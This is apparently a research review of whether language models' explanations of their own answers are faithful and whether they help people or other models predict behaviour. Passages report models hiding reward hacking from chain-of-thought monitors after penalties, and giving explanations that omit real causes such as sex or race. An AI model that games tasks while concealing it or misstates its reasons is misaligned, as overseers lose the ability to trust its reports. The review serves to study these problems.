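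The overall gains are harder to interpret because, without an explanation, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model had kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. Its overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points. If the models kept their answers in about 63% of the pairs, the drop in these errors alone would account for the entire gain. An explanation is useful if it correctly indicates that a small change to the input won't affect the answer. But any confident explanation might lead a predictor to expect the same answer, whether or not the explanation gave the model's real reason.

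### Where explanations mislead

The explanations were least helpful on the moral dilemmas, where NSG averaged 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes records. For some models, the explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30% on the dilemmas.

In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which suggests that the choice was based on sex rather than the stated principle. Each choice was a single sample, so chance could have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar misleading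 explanation on the same dilemma.

The model might have had an incentive to hide such a reason, since companies train models not to discriminate. To see whether this was common, Mayne and colleagues checked which differences between two cases made a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the income task, these were mainly differences in education and occupation, while race, sex and age had almost no effect. In the breast cancer task, a difference in whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the rate of such explanations by 83%. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant but complicated facts, rather than trying to conceal social bias.

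That conclusion is reasonable for the average case but doesn't rule out concealment in particular cases. If a model rarely uses race, omitting race from its explanations will rarely mislead anyone, and the average will look neutral. Mayne and colleagues describe an income prediction by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that changed when they varied race and marital status, though its explanation had mentioned neither. The same kind of omission occurred with religion in the loan experiment.

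The rate of highly misleading explanations includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway. With no explanation, they missed more than a quarter of the answers on average. So the 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 is not the share of its explanations that turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

### Does a model know something an outsider doesn't?

If predictors became more accurate when given any sensible explanation, the gains would be weak evidence that models can report their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

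| Models being predicted | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, a model's own explanations were better for predicting its answers than another model's explanations, and the difference is too consistent to be noise. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 explained this mainly by the employee's short time at the company, and Claude by a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee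 who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors got these answers right when they had read the model's own explanation and wrong when they had read the other model's.

Still, the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For Gemini 3, the 2.7-point difference in NSG amounts to about 0.7 points of accuracy, because the predictors were wrong only about 27% of the time to begin with. A model with no access to Gemini's internals could therefore provide most of the information that helped the predictors.

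It was also fairly easy for the original model's explanation to do better in this comparison, because the substitute came from a model that was explaining its own answer, not trying to work out why the first model had given the same one. A model that gives a lot of weight to time at the company will tend to mention it, which helps a predictor even if the model has no insight into how it reached this particular decision. A harder test would compare the model's explanations with those of an outsider that had studied the model.

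Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning that it can predict that behaviour better than another model can. They used claims that CHIVE produces about whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then tested both on new claims. Qwen predicted its own behaviour no better than Llama did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with claims about Llama, Llama had no advantage either.

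Earlier experiments with hints also disagree. Karvonen and colleagues report that one from 2024 found no privileged access, while one from 2026, which used the same two models as their own study, did find it. They suggest that the effect may be fragile. They also suggest that models may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes longer when the behaviour is varied, so self-knowledge would appear only after more training.

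The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Karvonen and colleagues tested small models trained to make yes-or-no predictions about odd behaviour. Mayne and colleagues included much larger models and tested explanations written without special training, mostly about structured records. The evidence so far suggests that privileged access, if it exists, adds little to what an outside reader learns from an explanation.

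### Explaining odd behaviour

The gains on structured records did not carry over to the behaviour that CHIVE collects from ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own unexpected behaviour, then gave the explanations to five predictor models ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors were no more accurate with either model's explanations than with the conversation alone.

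Karvonen and colleagues think the result may differ from the earlier one because the tasks are different. A patient record has about ten features, so an explanation that picks out the two or three important ones tells the reader a lot. A conversation contains many more possible causes. CHIVE also selects surprising behaviour, which is harder to explain than a typical answer. But people are probably more likely to ask a model for its reasons when it has surprised them, so difficulty explaining surprising behaviour is an important weakness.

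Reading the chain of thought doesn't always help either. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position had mattered far more than its popularity.

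In another case, the chain of thought left out a key decision rather than giving a false reason for it. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, it planned the timeline without discussing how to portray him. Replacing Wilson with a fictional name cut the peace-seeking portrayal to 3 responses in 30. Karvonen and colleagues offer these as examples and do not estimate how common such cases are.

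### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training may already make explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues tested copies of the open model Olmo 3 that its developers had released from each stage of training. NSG was flat or falling while the model learned from general text, then rose overall during the later stages that turned it into an assistant. The largest version finished at 34.3%. These results come from one family of models, and one of the later stages lowered the score, so the pattern may not be general.

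Karvonen and colleagues tried to teach models to explain themselves faithfully by training them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. This worked fairly well even on tests with hints, which the training didn't include. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always claimed that its answer would change if the user's opinion were removed. After training, it made that claim in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of the cases where it was false.

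Teaching models to write explanations was less successful. The researchers trained both Qwen models on reports that listed the causes CHIVE had found and the experiments supporting them. Qwen3-8B then cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected its answer, up from 1%, but also in 82% of cases where it had made no difference. The model had learned to give this explanation but not when it applied, which a test using only cases where the opinion mattered would have missed. The larger Qwen3.5-397B did better, citing the opinion in 61% of cases where it mattered and 31% where it didn't.

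When the odd behaviour came from new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Training had made the explanations more detailed, but their confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour were often wrong. Weak predictors had few good guesses to abandon, because they predicted poorly from the conversation alone. Strong predictors could already guess well, and sometimes gave up a good guess because of a bad explanation.

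Results on questions with hints may exaggerate what training achieves. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 on a more general set.

Training can also make explanations less faithful, especially when it penalises a model for what it admits. 科学なるほど新聞 describes a 2025 study by OpenAI in which a monitor that read a model's chain of thought caught 95% of one kind of cheating on programming tests, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught about 60%. When the researchers penalised another model for thoughts about cheating, it still cheated, though less, and no longer mentioned the cheating in its chain of thought.

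Google saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

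If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as those signs did, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful. But someone who saw only that it was discussing shortcuts less would have concluded that its behaviour had improved.

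## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations sometimes help people predict a model's output, but less reliably than the experiments with language-model observers suggest. People's predictions improved most when an explanation revealed something simple that they would not have guessed, such as that an image classifier tells wolves from huskies by the background. In other experiments, explanations helped little or not at all, and one made people's predictions worse even though it was completely true.

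### Attributions and other computed explanations

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the answers of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students took two kinds of test. In one, they studied 16 of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases, then studied the same 16 with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so the students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

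Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the review model's answers and 71% of the income model's. LIME, a method that approximates the model's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income model (95% range roughly 2 to 20) but by only one point on the review model. Showing the students a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points when they had to predict the effect of an edit, but not in the other test. No other method clearly helped, including a combination of methods that the students rated among the best. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass their threshold by chance, so even the two clear results are uncertain.

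One of their failures involved an explanation that may well have been accurate. The review model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that answer. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two later words. The condition no longer applied, so the explanation did not indicate what the model would do. The model changed its answer, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this after participants saw explanations from the various methods.

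Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that students in that experiment always saw the cases without explanations first, so practice could have raised their later scores. They instead recruited 1,150 participants online and tested each condition on different people. Participants studied an image classifier's answers alongside heat maps of the areas that had influenced it, then predicted its answers to new images without any maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the image, which were made without using the classifier.

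The table shows how often participants predicted correctly in the last of three sessions, with about 30 people in each group. The first classifier relied on the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third sorted ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, and half of its answers were wrong.

| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
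|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |

The maps helped a lot with the first classifier, which people could understand almost entirely by seeing that the background mattered. They helped less with leaves, and no method helped consistently with ImageNet. A heat map shows where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of identifying the evidence and the complexity of the map predicted the failures better than standard measures of faithfulness did.

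Those measures did not predict when a method would help people. This suggests that once a map has some connection to the model, a better faithfulness score may not make it more useful. Faithfulness may still matter, since the unrelated maps gave no clear benefit on any task.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be too complicated to use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to guess what prices a model would predict for New York apartments. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results, so its weights were a complete explanation. Some participants had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a version with eight. Only some people in each group saw the weights. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions on the ten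 ordinary apartments used for the main comparison.

Of the 998 people who were given a model, those who saw two weights guessed its predictions best. A rough calculation from the reported statistics puts them about 0.9 standard deviations ahead of the other groups. Those who saw eight weights did worst, about 0.6 standard deviations behind the others, even though half of the participants had seen no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same result in another experiment with lower prices. They suspect that eight weights were too much information.

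### When the model is wrong

People start with expectations about a model, and an explanation is useful only if it changes them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed people 89 photographs with two possible labels for each, one of them correct, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had got 30 of the photographs right and 59 wrong.

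The 41 people who saw no explanation correctly predicted the classifier's label 73% of the time, apparently because they expected it to label the photographs as they would. Another 46 people saw heat maps with the photographs. The maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, but lowered it by about three when the classifier was right. People's predictions were less accurate with the maps on 33 of the 89 photographs.

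The average gain was 8 points, but this depends on the unusually high number of mistakes. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the maps would lower users' prediction accuracy by about one point overall (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3). They could still help a user who mainly wanted to anticipate mistakes.

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people interpret a heat map. A person compares it with the map they would draw themselves to justify each label. If *x* is the photograph, *e* the heat map and *c* a label, then

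P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

P(c | x) is how likely the person thought label *c* was before seeing the map. The similarity is how closely the heat map matches the map people would draw for that label, and λ controls how quickly a mismatch reduces belief in the label.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 73% chance that the classifier chose the correct label. The heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to the drawing for that label and 0.7 to the drawing for the other label. With λ set to 5 for illustration, the odds that the classifier was correct fall from 2.7:1 to about 0.37:1, a probability of 27%, so the person now expects a mistake.

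To test this, the researchers had other people draw the maps. The model's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with what participants did. Some of that correlation comes from using the first group's guesses as the starting beliefs, but the full model also predicted better than a version that ignored the heat maps.

The formula does not include whether the heat map is faithful. If the theory is right, a misleading map that resembles the one a person would have drawn will be just as persuasive as a faithful one. The experiment did not test this, because all its maps came from the same method.

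### Telling people where a model fails

A more direct approach is to tell people what a model tends to get wrong, without explaining why. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such statements behaviour descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

The experiment's 225 participants identified satellite images, birds or fake reviews. They were not asked to predict the AI's output, so the experiment shows only indirectly whether they could anticipate its answers. Some worked alone, some with an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some with the same AI plus descriptions of its accuracy on particular groups of items. Each person labelled 30 items, ten of which came from those groups, where the AI did much worse than usual.

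The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items that had a description, and they relied on the AI more for the other items, where it was more accurate. Knowing where the AI was weak apparently made people more willing to follow it elsewhere. The descriptions did not always help, because some failures were obvious without them, and people sometimes knew that the AI was wrong but could not find the right answer.

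Cabrera and colleagues expected people to trust the AI more and find it more helpful when they had the descriptions. Neither rating changed significantly, even though people's behaviour did, so the ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

### Explanations that models write

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a related question. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was reasonable about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, when GPT-4 said it was not.

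Online workers who had passed a qualifying test judged what each explanation implied about further yes-or-no questions. When they thought an explanation settled the answer, they correctly predicted the model's answer about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. Explanations written before the answer were no better than those written after it.

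How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's behaviour. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.02, although different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at nearly 0.4. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without explanations. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

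The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, and persuasive details could mislead. One volunteer dropped a correct prediction about police officers because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

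Nearly all of these experiments used questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation usually can't identify the exact summary a model will write but can narrow the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for a model's written reasoning. Its 50 participants looked for planted errors and rated their trust, but did not predict the model's answers.

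### Did any of these experiments vary faithfulness?

Pando compared faithful, misleading and absent explanations with language-model agents, but none of the experiments with people made the same comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always showed people true weights and varied how many they showed. Cabrera and colleagues compared descriptions with no descriptions, but included no false ones. Hase and Bansal, Yang and colleagues, and Hong and Roth used explanations from real methods or models without controlling how faithful they were. A lack of benefit in those experiments could mean that the explanations were wrong or that people could not use them.

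Colin and colleagues showed some people unrelated heat maps, to separate the effect of useful information from the effect of seeing any map. On images of huskies and wolves, these people did about as well as people who saw no maps. On ImageNet, they were 10 points less accurate than people who saw no maps in the last session but two points more accurate in the first, so this is weak evidence of harm.

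Chen and colleagues also made GPT models justify answers they had not chosen. These forced explanations led to correct predictions only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Normal explanations of the same kind led to correct predictions 83% of the time. But annotators were instructed to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, so they could not reject one they distrusted. The result therefore shows how badly a false explanation can mislead someone who believes it, but not how many people would believe it.

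### Can language models stand in for people?

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which GPT-4 predicts the behaviour of two smaller language models. The models answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as power seeking and flattery. For each new question, GPT-4 gets ten similar ones with the model's answers and estimates how likely the model is to answer yes. The new questions include details that appear in none of the examples, so GPT-4 can't just copy an earlier answer.

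No explanation method did better than the examples alone when averaged over all topics. The researchers measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect prediction. With the examples alone, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, including the models' own reasons and attribution scores, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

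GPT-4 could use explanations when they contained the right information. In a separate test, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula whose weights they knew. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 with no explanation to 0.30 with a rough but true description of the formula, and to 0.16 with the actual weights. The test did not include false explanations. The results suggest that the explanations in the main test contained little useful information, though a formula may also be easier to apply than a description of a language model.

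Ten people then spent 40 hours each making predictions on a sample of the same questions. Again, no method clearly beat the examples alone overall, but on hiring decisions, models' own reasons and attribution scores helped people. They did not help GPT-4, which already predicted those answers almost perfectly and was more accurate than people in nearly every comparison. A benchmark that uses GPT-4 could therefore miss explanations that would help a person.

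The other direct comparisons had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In Hong and Roth's experiment, the language model matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, while two people guessing at random would match about 50% of the time. Explanations also helped the language models far more than people.

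Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for personal judgement than an open-ended prediction of what a model will do. Hong and Roth also let the language models give no prediction, and apparently counted this as a wrong answer. Explanations may therefore have raised the models' scores partly by making them answer more often. Language models seem a reasonable substitute for people in working out what an explanation implies, but a poor guide to how much the explanation will help people.

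*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to predict the first and uses its accuracy to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing a positive correlation with human evaluations. Even close agreement with human ratings would not settle whether explanations help people predict a model, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with the explanations they rated highly.

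Language models may also predict well without using the explanations much. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the output of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so always choosing the correct label would score 50%. Yet with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the predictors scored over 70% on several datasets. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same cases were hard for both.

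Explanations changed few of the predictors' answers. In one test on professional biographies, one method described the classifier's dentist category with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used words such as "Professor" and "Scholarship". The predictors averaged 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

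Hiding the category names, so that predictors had to learn them from the examples and explanations, created another problem. The best "explanation" was the name of the hidden category, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including this trivial explanation as a comparison and testing more cases where the classifier is wrong.

The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with Normalized Simulatability Gain are evidence that language models can use explanations, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that a language model predicted another model better when told which sentence had most influenced that other model's answer. But Poché and colleagues found that their predictors mostly relied on their own view of the right answer, much as people did when they guessed an image classifier's labels. An explanation can correct such a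 guess only where the guess is wrong, and people and language models will often be wrong about different cases.

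## How do faithful and misleading explanations change people's decisions?

Explanations often make people follow a model's advice more, and misleading explanations can do this almost as well as faithful ones. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people followed the model 79% of the time when they saw which words carried the most weight in its verdict, and 73% of the time when they saw random words highlighted. Following advice more often makes decisions better or worse depending on whether the advice is usually right. Explanations can also help people reject bad advice, but the evidence for this comes mainly from cases where the explanation made the answer easy to check.

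An explanation can contribute to a bad decision in at least three ways. It can be false about the model, as when a lending model rejects an applicant because of religion but the explanation gives debt as the reason. It can be false about the world, as when it claims that people with two credit cards rarely repay their loans. It can also make a wrong answer, such as the rejection of someone who would have repaid, more convincing. Only the first kind of explanation is misleading in the sense defined earlier, but the clearest reports of harm come from experiments with the other two.

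### Random and misplaced highlights

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the hotel experiment. Participants judged whether each of 20 reviews was genuine or fake, with 80 people in each group. The model added up a weight for each word in a review and was right 87% of the time. Some people saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw ten words highlighted in the review, either the ten with the heaviest weights or ten chosen at random. The real highlights accurately showed which words mattered most to the model, but not whether each word counted towards genuine or fake. The random highlights gave false information about the model.

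People working alone got 51.1% of the reviews right, which is about chance. They got 61.9% right when they saw the model's verdict, and 72.5% when they also saw real highlights. People followed the model more often with either real or random highlights than with the verdict alone. They followed it 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, a difference too large to be chance. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues described earlier, random highlights produced most of the gain in accuracy that real ones did.

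Some simple arithmetic shows where these gains came from. When a question has two possible answers,

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

where a is how often the advice is right, R is how often people follow right advice, and W is how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the people with real highlights had followed the model 78.7% of the time whether it was right or wrong. They would have scored 71.2%, only about one point below their actual score. So nearly all of the benefit could have come from following a good model more often, without any better sense of when it was wrong. Lai and Tan found that people in every group followed right advice somewhat more than wrong advice, but in the group with real highlights this difference was not statistically significant.

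Other irrelevant details made people follow the model more. Lai and Tan found that people told the model was only 50% accurate followed it more than people told nothing about its accuracy, even though advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

The gains in this experiment were unusually large, probably because people were so bad at spotting fake reviews. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment with a much easier task, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including one from human experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points compared with showing the model's confidence alone.

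Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested random highlights with models of very different accuracy. They kept the data from 286 of the 327 people they recruited. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and its answers came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none.

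The researchers tested how faithful the highlights were by deleting all the other words. The classifiers gave their original answers at least 97% of the time from the faithful highlights alone, and 72% to 77% of the time from the random ones. The random highlights were therefore much less faithful, but they still carried some information, since guessing would have matched the original answers only 50% of the time.

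A classifier's accuracy affected people's trust more than its highlights did. The classifier that was right 76% of the time scored an average of 2.6 on a trust questionnaire with faithful highlights or none, and 2.2 with random ones. For the best classifier, faithful and random highlights each lowered the score from 3.0 to 2.7. The worst classifier scored about 2.0 with faithful highlights, random highlights or none.

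People's behaviour did not match these ratings. When the best classifier made a mistake, people with faithful highlights switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 36% of the cases where this could happen, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. If these figures are reliable, faithful highlights caused the most overreliance, or following of wrong advice. But this classifier made only about one mistake per set of tweets and each group had about 32 people, so each percentage is based on a handful of decisions. For the middling classifier, which made more mistakes, the rate was between 11% and 13% in all three groups. Papenmeier and colleagues describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

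A larger experiment with images found no clear effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs, with about 83 participants in each group. Everyone who received advice got it from the same model, but the accompanying heat maps differed. Faithful maps showed the parts of the photograph that had influenced the model, mostly around the eyes and other lines on the face. A second set came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third set highlighted random areas near the edge of the picture.

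| What people saw | Average error in years (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Photograph and model's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Guess and faithful map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Guess and map from the wrong model | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |

The model's guess helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference to people's errors or to how closely they followed the model. Average errors were lower with more faithful maps, though, and Chu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about a year, so a smaller effect is possible. Another group received the guess from an AI with a name, Pat, and a picture, which gave no information about the model. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with faithful maps.

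Some participants noticed that the maps made no sense and followed the advice anyway. One person shown random maps wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but that its age estimates sounded mostly correct. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the faithful maps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7.

### False explanations for correct advice

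Even when advice is right, a false explanation can make people doubt the advice or teach them something untrue. In *Don’t Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with 160 people, 40 in each of four groups. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, twelve with whatever support their group received, and then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

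The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produce both the advice and the explanations, and they made sure the advice was always correct. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style, so they were false about the world.

| Support during the twelve photographs | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
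|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had support, people with incorrect explanations did worse than people with correct ones. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one building in twelve. People with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than people who had only the advice. The advice was always right, so every mistake in the three groups with advice came from rejecting it, and the harm during the task was too little reliance on the AI.

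Spitzer and colleagues call their overall finding a misinformation effect, a term from memory research for when false information received after an event distorts people's memory of it. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than that term suggests. Once they no longer had the support, people who had read incorrect explanations classified buildings about as well as people who had received only advice. They scored nine points lower than people who had read correct explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. All three groups with advice had improved by 11 to 14 points since the start.

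The clearest sign of lasting harm came when people described the styles in writing. Those who had read incorrect explanations scored about eight points lower than those who had received only advice, a difference that was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not score significantly lower than people who had read correct explanations or received no help. The incorrect explanations may therefore have damaged people's understanding of the styles, but the experiment does not show that they made people worse at recognising buildings.

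The incorrect explanations did not make people suspicious of the AI either. Average trust was 47% among people who read them, 49% among those who read correct explanations and 45% among those who received only advice.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Explanations can do more damage when the advice is wrong. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies what happens when someone deliberately attaches a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani raised the same concern about conventional models in 2020. According to Spitzer and colleagues, they found that incorrect explanations could affect people's trust in AI in legal and criminal-justice settings.

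In the 2026 experiment, 205 people each read 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong and 10 were right. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and gave the main basis for their rating. They named the explanation about 65% of the time for both right and wrong answers. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

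This comparison probably understates how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves out the cases where they relied on something else. When people said they relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers 5.76 on average and wrong ones 4.47. They also cited their own knowledge more often when the answer was right (25% against 20%). Still, the average rating for wrong answers was above the midpoint of the scale in both sets of cases.

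The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. Participants rated their trust but didn't have to act on the answer. Ratings and behaviour can differ, as they did in the tweet experiment, so the ratings don't show how many people would have followed the wrong advice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Most participants also read explanations supporting those predictions, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

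The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often than when they saw only its prediction, and somewhat persuasive ones probably did too. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly raise reliance, perhaps because people found the language excessive, but they slowed people's decisions.

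A small change in accuracy could have gone undetected. By the formula above, if advice is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often, whether or not it is correct, their accuracy rises by only two points. Still, people seem to have been better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did.

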